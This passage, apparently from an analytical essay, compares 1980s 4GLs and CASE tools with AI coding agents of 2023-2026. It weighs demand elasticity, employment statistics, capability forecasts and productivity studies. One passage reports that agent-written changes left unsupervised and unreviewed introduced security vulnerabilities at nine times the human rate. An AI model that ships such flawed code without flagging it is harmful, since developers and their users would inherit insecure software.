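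The tools are equally productive in both cases, but the developers keep their jobs in one and about half lose them in the other. The Foundation expected most organisations to choose something in between.

For a whole economy, the outcome depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that a tool makes developers g times as productive and that the price of software falls in step, to 1/g of what it was. If the elasticity is e, customers now buy g^e times as much software. Each unit takes only 1/g of the labour it used to, so

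new employment / old employment = g^e × (1/g) = g^(e−1)

If developers become five times as productive and e is 1.2, customers buy 6.9 times as much software and employment rises by 38 per cent. If e is 0.8, they buy 3.6 times as much and employment falls by about 28 per cent. If e is exactly 1, employment does not change. Tebbutt was in effect guessing that e was above 1 when he wrote in 1981 that program generators would improve the prospects of data processing staff.

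The price may fall by less than the rule assumes. In the Foundation's model, output per developer rises nearly fourfold, but the total cost per system falls by only about a third, because the department still has to pay for computers to run the systems. If users had to pay that full cost, demand would need an elasticity of about three to keep every developer busy. Demand in 1985 may have been strong enough for a while, since users had backlogs of requests that they were already willing to pay for. But once a company has automated most of what it wants to, a further fall in price may bring in little new work.

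We can't infer e from the growth of computing jobs after 1980, because the rule describes what happens when only the price changes, and much else was changing. According to Beckhusen, annual sales of personal computers rose from about 40,000 in 1976 to over a million in 1980 and nearly 20 million in 1990. Packaged software became an industry, and later the web gave almost every business a reason to commission software. These changes would have raised demand even if programmers had kept writing everything in COBOL.

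The number of IT workers grew by a factor of 1.9 between 1980 and 1990. This is not evidence that better tools created jobs, because the same growth could have happened in two ways. Other causes could have multiplied the work by 1.6 while the tools raised employment by a fifth, or they could have multiplied the work almost fourfold while the tools halved the number of people needed to do it. The growth does rule out the simplest prediction, that tools which greatly speed up programming must soon reduce the number of people who make software.

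### The slowdown since 2022

According to the newest official counts, employers had 1,687,890 software developers and 519,530 systems analysts in May 2025. In the household survey for that year, unemployment was 3.3 per cent among developers, 2.6 per cent among systems analysts and 2.2 per cent among programmers, all below the 4.3 per cent rate for all workers. The rate for web developers was 10.6 per cent, but that estimate is less reliable because only 74,000 of them were in the labour force.

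Both surveys could miss a recent change in hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its May 2025 estimates on three years of employer responses, the oldest from November 2022. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never found work as a developer does not count as an unemployed developer.

The count of programmers has also been erratic. In March 2025 Fortune reported that programmers' employment had fallen by 27.5 per cent. The full-time series in the household survey fell from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then rose to 352,000 in 2025. Because the occupation is small and its boundary is vague, changes of this size are weak evidence either way.

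On 27 August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its projections for 2025 to 2035. Its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that developer jobs will grow 10 per cent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, and that jobs for developers and testers together will also grow 10 per cent. Two years earlier the Bureau had projected 17 per cent growth for the combined group from 2023 to 2033. For programmers, by contrast, it projected a 9.6 per cent fall in employment from 2023 to 2033, and a year later a 6 per cent fall from 2024 to 2034.

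The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, because the Bureau has no data to estimate how AI will affect productivity in different industries. The projected growth is therefore not an official judgement that AI will not replace developers, though people sometimes cite it as one. If technology advances much faster than in the past, the Bureau warns, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". With the projections it also released a ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI can do or assist with. TechInformed reported that web developers were among the 206 occupations in the highest group, but the ranking does not show which jobs will disappear.

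Payroll records can pick up changes sooner than these surveys. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak, while that of older developers had held up or grown. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment in the youngest group fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. The decline came mainly where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

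Many economists doubted that AI was the main cause of the downturn. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to over 5 per cent by mid-2023, which made it more expensive to finance projects that would take years to pay off. Technology companies had also hired very quickly in 2020 and 2021, and many cut staff when growth slowed. Job advertisements for developers were already falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and its early versions could do only a small part of a developer's job. AI therefore cannot have started the downturn, though it may have prolonged it.

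Brynjolfsson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They compared young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and month, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. The pattern also remained when they excluded technology companies. This is good evidence against the idea that struggling firms happened to employ many young people in exposed jobs. It is less conclusive for developers. A bank that had hired too many developers in 2021 might stop recruiting junior developers but keep recruiting other junior staff, and in this comparison the difference would look like an effect of AI.

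The Budget Lab at Yale University's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no sign of widespread disruption in the labour market as a whole. The mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than it had when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. This is consistent with the payroll study, because young developers are too small a group to alter the national mix much.

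More recent data on vacancies fit the AI explanation better. A report by Goldman Sachs economists, quoted in the Daily Herald, found that job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations highly exposed to substitution by AI, and had fallen more gradually in other occupations. But employers had recruited unusually heavily during the pandemic in several of the exposed occupations, including software development.

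Interest rates and over-hiring best explain when the decline began, while AI more directly explains why it was concentrated among the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI. Both explanations can be true, since a company under pressure to cut costs has more reason to see whether its senior developers can manage with AI and fewer juniors. Junior hiring should recover once companies have worked off the surplus if over-hiring was the main cause, but should stay low even as demand for software grows if AI was. The detailed official counts for 2026, the first full year in which many companies had capable coding agents, are not due until 2027.

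## The episode as an argument about AI coding agents, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the computer scientist Matt Welsh compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. According to Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, Welsh believed that traditional programming was headed for extinction and that AI systems would write most software. The analyst Joe McKendrick soon replied with an essay called "It's the end of programming as we know it — again". According to Slashdot's *Analyst Mocks the Idea That It's 'The End of Programming' Again*, McKendrick listed earlier movements that had promised to automate programming or hand it to end users, starting with CASE tools and 4GLs.

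### The forecasts and their results

Welsh set no date for his forecast, so it cannot yet have failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a timeline at a March 2025 event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what an application should do and make the overall design decisions.

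The 90 per cent forecast fell due in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Amodei did not say whose code he meant, but the verdict is surely right for software in general. In February 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, made about 4 per cent of the changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. Other tools added to that, and many developers submit AI-written code under their own names, but the total was probably far below 90 per cent. At the leading AI laboratories, however, AI was writing most of the code by late 2026.

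Amodei's next forecast is still unresolved and runs until January 2027. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from end to end, as Rahul M (2026) reported in *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do*. Fortune (2026) shortened this to engineers being six to 12 months from obsolete, dropping the "might" and the "most". The title of Martin's book had simplified his argument in the same way.

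The "all" in that forecast looks very likely to prove wrong. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. Whether agents do "most" of an engineer's work depends on how one divides it up.

Companies have not replaced their engineers en masse either. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) examined layoffs that executives or the press had attributed to AI and found other causes. The payments company Block, for example, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York State asks employers to tick a box if AI contributed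 to a mass layoff, and by late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons to leave the box blank, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI is more likely to slow hiring than to cause dismissals.

Cautious forecasters have been wrong too. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's middle estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very imprecise, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

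### Who cites the 1980s, and for what

Schwab (2025), in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, presents COBOL, CASE tools, Visual Basic, low-code platforms and AI as one recurring dream. Ivan Turkovic told a similar story in January 2026 and included 4GLs by name. Both writers combine three arguments:

- Forecasts of software without programmers have always failed.
- Specifying and understanding a system is the hard part, and tools do not remove it.
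- Cheaper software creates demand for more software, and so for more developers.

Others use only part of this. Dave Thomas, in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* (2025), argues that companies have forgotten the "painful lessons" of the 1980s and 1990s, but never mentions 4GLs or CASE. He draws his lesson from projects that tried to write a complete specification first and failed because people don't know what they want. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly bases his argument mainly on demand. Willison, who reproduced Martin's preface, remarked that it echoed today's fears about developers' careers but drew no forecast from it.

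The arguments need separate tests. AI could learn to specify software even if people find it hard, and demand for software could grow enormously without creating work for human developers.

### Five failures in a row

Turkovic counts five earlier promises: COBOL in 1959, expert systems in 1973, 4GLs in 1985, CASE tools in 1995 and no-code platforms in 2015. Turkovic concludes that there is "no reason to believe this time is fundamentally different".

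A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an idea of how much such a run can prove. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and that at the outset all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. A value of p makes n failures in a row happen with probability (1 − p)^n, so after those failures each value gets a weight in that proportion. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is the weighted average of p:

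chance of success = ∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With n = 5 the probability is one in seven, or about 14 per cent, and it would take 18 failures to bring it down to one in twenty. A common alternative starting assumption, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, makes it one in twelve. Either way, five failures are a reason to doubt the next promise, but a one-in-seven chance of losing an occupation would still worry most people who work in it.

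The result also depends on what counts as success. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* describes a case missing from Turkovic's list, IBM's Fortran compiler. In the 1950s, when programmers wrote machine instructions by hand, the compiler could turn about 50 statements into a program that would have needed 1,000 of those instructions. A survey at the time found that by 1958 it was producing over half the code on IBM's computers. If success means automating most of what programmers do at the time, the compiler succeeded, and one success in six attempts raises Laplace's estimate to (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or one in four. If success means needing fewer programmers, the compiler failed, because the profession grew, and the estimate falls to one in eight.

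4GLs do not fit either definition neatly. They did let users write their own reports, and Turkovic tests a prediction that Martin did not make.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the attempts are alike and independent. 4GLs, CASE tools and no-code platforms all required a person to enter an exact description in a form the supplier had foreseen. If they all failed for that reason, they are closer to one trial than to three. If all five cases failed for that reason, they would count as a single failure, and the rule would give the next attempt a one-in-three chance of success.

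Welsh drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. In his slides for a May 2023 talk, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), he wrote that fifty years of research on programming languages had done "nothing to improve the state of affairs". Even with better languages and tools, people still had to write, maintain and understand the programs, and Welsh thought AI could take over that role. He exaggerated the failure, since 4GLs brought several-fold gains on suitable work. But if AI does not share the earlier tools' limitations, we can learn little about it from their record.

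### How far the tools are alike

| | 4GLs, generators and CASE tools | AI coding agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of applications | Mostly business systems built around a database | Almost any kind of program, with weaker results where success is hard to check |
| Vague instructions | The user had to supply every detail the tool asked for | The agent fills gaps with plausible guesses |
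| Existing code | Mostly limited to what the tool had generated | Agents read and change code that other people wrote |
| Testing and repair | Some tools checked a design for completeness; people found errors of logic | Agents run the program, read the errors and try again; people review the result |
| Running cost | Finished programs often needed more computer power | Agents cost money while they write; the finished program runs like any other |
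| Speed of improvement | New versions over several years | Large gains within months |

An agent can often work out what "Print Nicely", the example in the *Practical Computing* editorial, should mean. If the rest of the program handles invoices, it can choose A4 paper and two decimal places. The remaining danger is that it chooses wrongly and nobody notices. Thomas makes this complaint about people who run AI-written programs without understanding them.

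Agents' ability to work on existing code may matter even more, because 1980s computing departments spent so much of their time on maintenance. Schwab notes that with CASE tools, maintenance became a nightmare once the code and the diagrams no longer matched. Agents start from the code itself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat, a collection of logs in which open-source developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code.

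The same logs show the limits of testing and repair. Only 44 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the developers' saved changes. When users neither supervised the agent nor reviewed its code, the changes introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of work done by humans alone. The developers volunteered their logs, so these rates may not be typical.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for AI coding agents than it was for 4GLs. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. In October 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). At Opus prices, a job that reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost $60, much less than a day of an American developer's time. Large teams of agents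 can cost far more, and reviewing the code adds to the cost.

The speed of improvement has no equivalent in the 1980s. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The index covers many kinds of remote work besides software, and the best agent still fell short on more than half the projects, but the 2025 score was a very poor guide to what agents could do about a year later.

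The time horizons METR estimates for AI systems have also lengthened fast, but they are easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who knows the project could do.

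Data from inside companies is consistent with this warning. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. For tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The two companies may define a task differently from METR, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

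In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. The models did worst on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

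### Is specification still the hard part?

Schwab gives the example of a shop that wants to check stock, take payment and send a confirmation when a customer places an order. Someone has to decide what happens if another order has reserved the last item, or if the email service is down. Schwab argues that making such decisions is software development, whether the result is a COBOL program or an AI prompt. This is close to Brooks's point about essential difficulty.

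Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed modern version of the argument. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They say AI has compressed execution but left the other two parts largely unchanged. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents increased lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30 per cent.

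The formula for speeding up part of a job, from the discussion of Brooks, shows what these figures would imply. If an eightfold gain in coding makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast, then

1.3 = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/8)

and c, the share of the work that agents speed up, is about 26 per cent. That is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time on coding. It is only a rough check, because eight times as many lines is not eight times as much useful code, and releases vary in size.

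Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, provide firmer evidence of a bottleneck. They followed 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over to the firms' output or employment. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

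AI coding tools have changed faster than experiments could measure their effect on individual developers. In early 2025 METR let experienced open-source developers choose tasks in their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the same developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Neither follow-up result rules out zero effect.

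METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the gain from AI. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The original finding of a slowdown is therefore sound for the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to those of late 2026.

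METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours to speed up the same script for training an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with only one task, and its result was easy to measure, which probably favoured the AI. The study also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

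Anthropic's engineers are the best example of a team that has reorganised its work around agents. They ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how this had affected the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

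The specification argument would predict this gap between a doubling of progress and an eightfold increase in code. The absence of a clear bottleneck, however, counts against the claim that the outer layers will hold. Outsiders can't weigh this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Thomas points out that people don't know what they want, and he recommends building in small steps and letting users react to each one. Agents speed up these steps, as 4GLs sped up prototyping. A user who can see and reject five versions in an afternoon may need less help from developers to find out what they want, at least for a small system.

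In reply to the specification argument, Amodei accepts that people are needed for now. He said in 2025 that AI will make programmers more productive as long as there are parts of the job it does badly, but he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". The history of 4GLs and CASE cannot refute this, because those tools never made the decisions themselves.

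Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it too, so human judgement moves on to harder decisions. They add that law and professional norms can keep people accountable for the software, with engineers supervising agents much as a crane operator supervises a crane. This is a good reason to expect that some engineers will remain, but the number could be small, since one crane operator can lift as much as a large gang of labourers.

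### Demand when agents can do the new work

O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and that the opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold. Companies would then need twice as many programmers. He adds that employment falls only once demand is satisfied, and he believes demand for software is far from satisfied.

Recent figures are consistent with strong demand for software. US developers' productivity grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent over the previous two decades, according to a Boston University report, TPRI (2026). Software output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year, so the number of developers could keep rising. TPRI calls the recent data only suggestive because the series is short.

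O'Reilly's calculation assumes that every new piece of software still needs a programmer, if only for a tenth of the former time. Suppose instead that people take part in only a share h of the work and agents do the rest alone. The employment rule from the previous section then becomes

new employment / old employment = h × g^(e−1)

In O'Reilly's example the second factor is 2, so employment falls if h drops below a half. In the earlier example, with developers five times as productive and an elasticity of 1.2, employment would fall once agents did more than about 28 per cent of the work alone. Cheaper software might raise demand further and offset some of the loss, but if h reaches zero, employment does too, however much demand grows.

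This is where the 1980s differ most from the present. 4GLs were no use for writing word processors, games or, later, web browsers, so when demand spread to these products it created work for programmers. An agent that can write almost any kind of program can take on much of the new work too. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, demand helps engineers only because AI is a poor substitute for them, which economists call a low elasticity of substitution.

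The demand argument therefore depends on the specification argument. In late 2026 the condition still held for most professional software, because people had to decide what to build and review what the agents wrote. It held less well for small, one-off tools, which more and more people were making with AI for their own use. Few of them would have hired a programmer, so this new demand neither took much work from developers nor created much for them.
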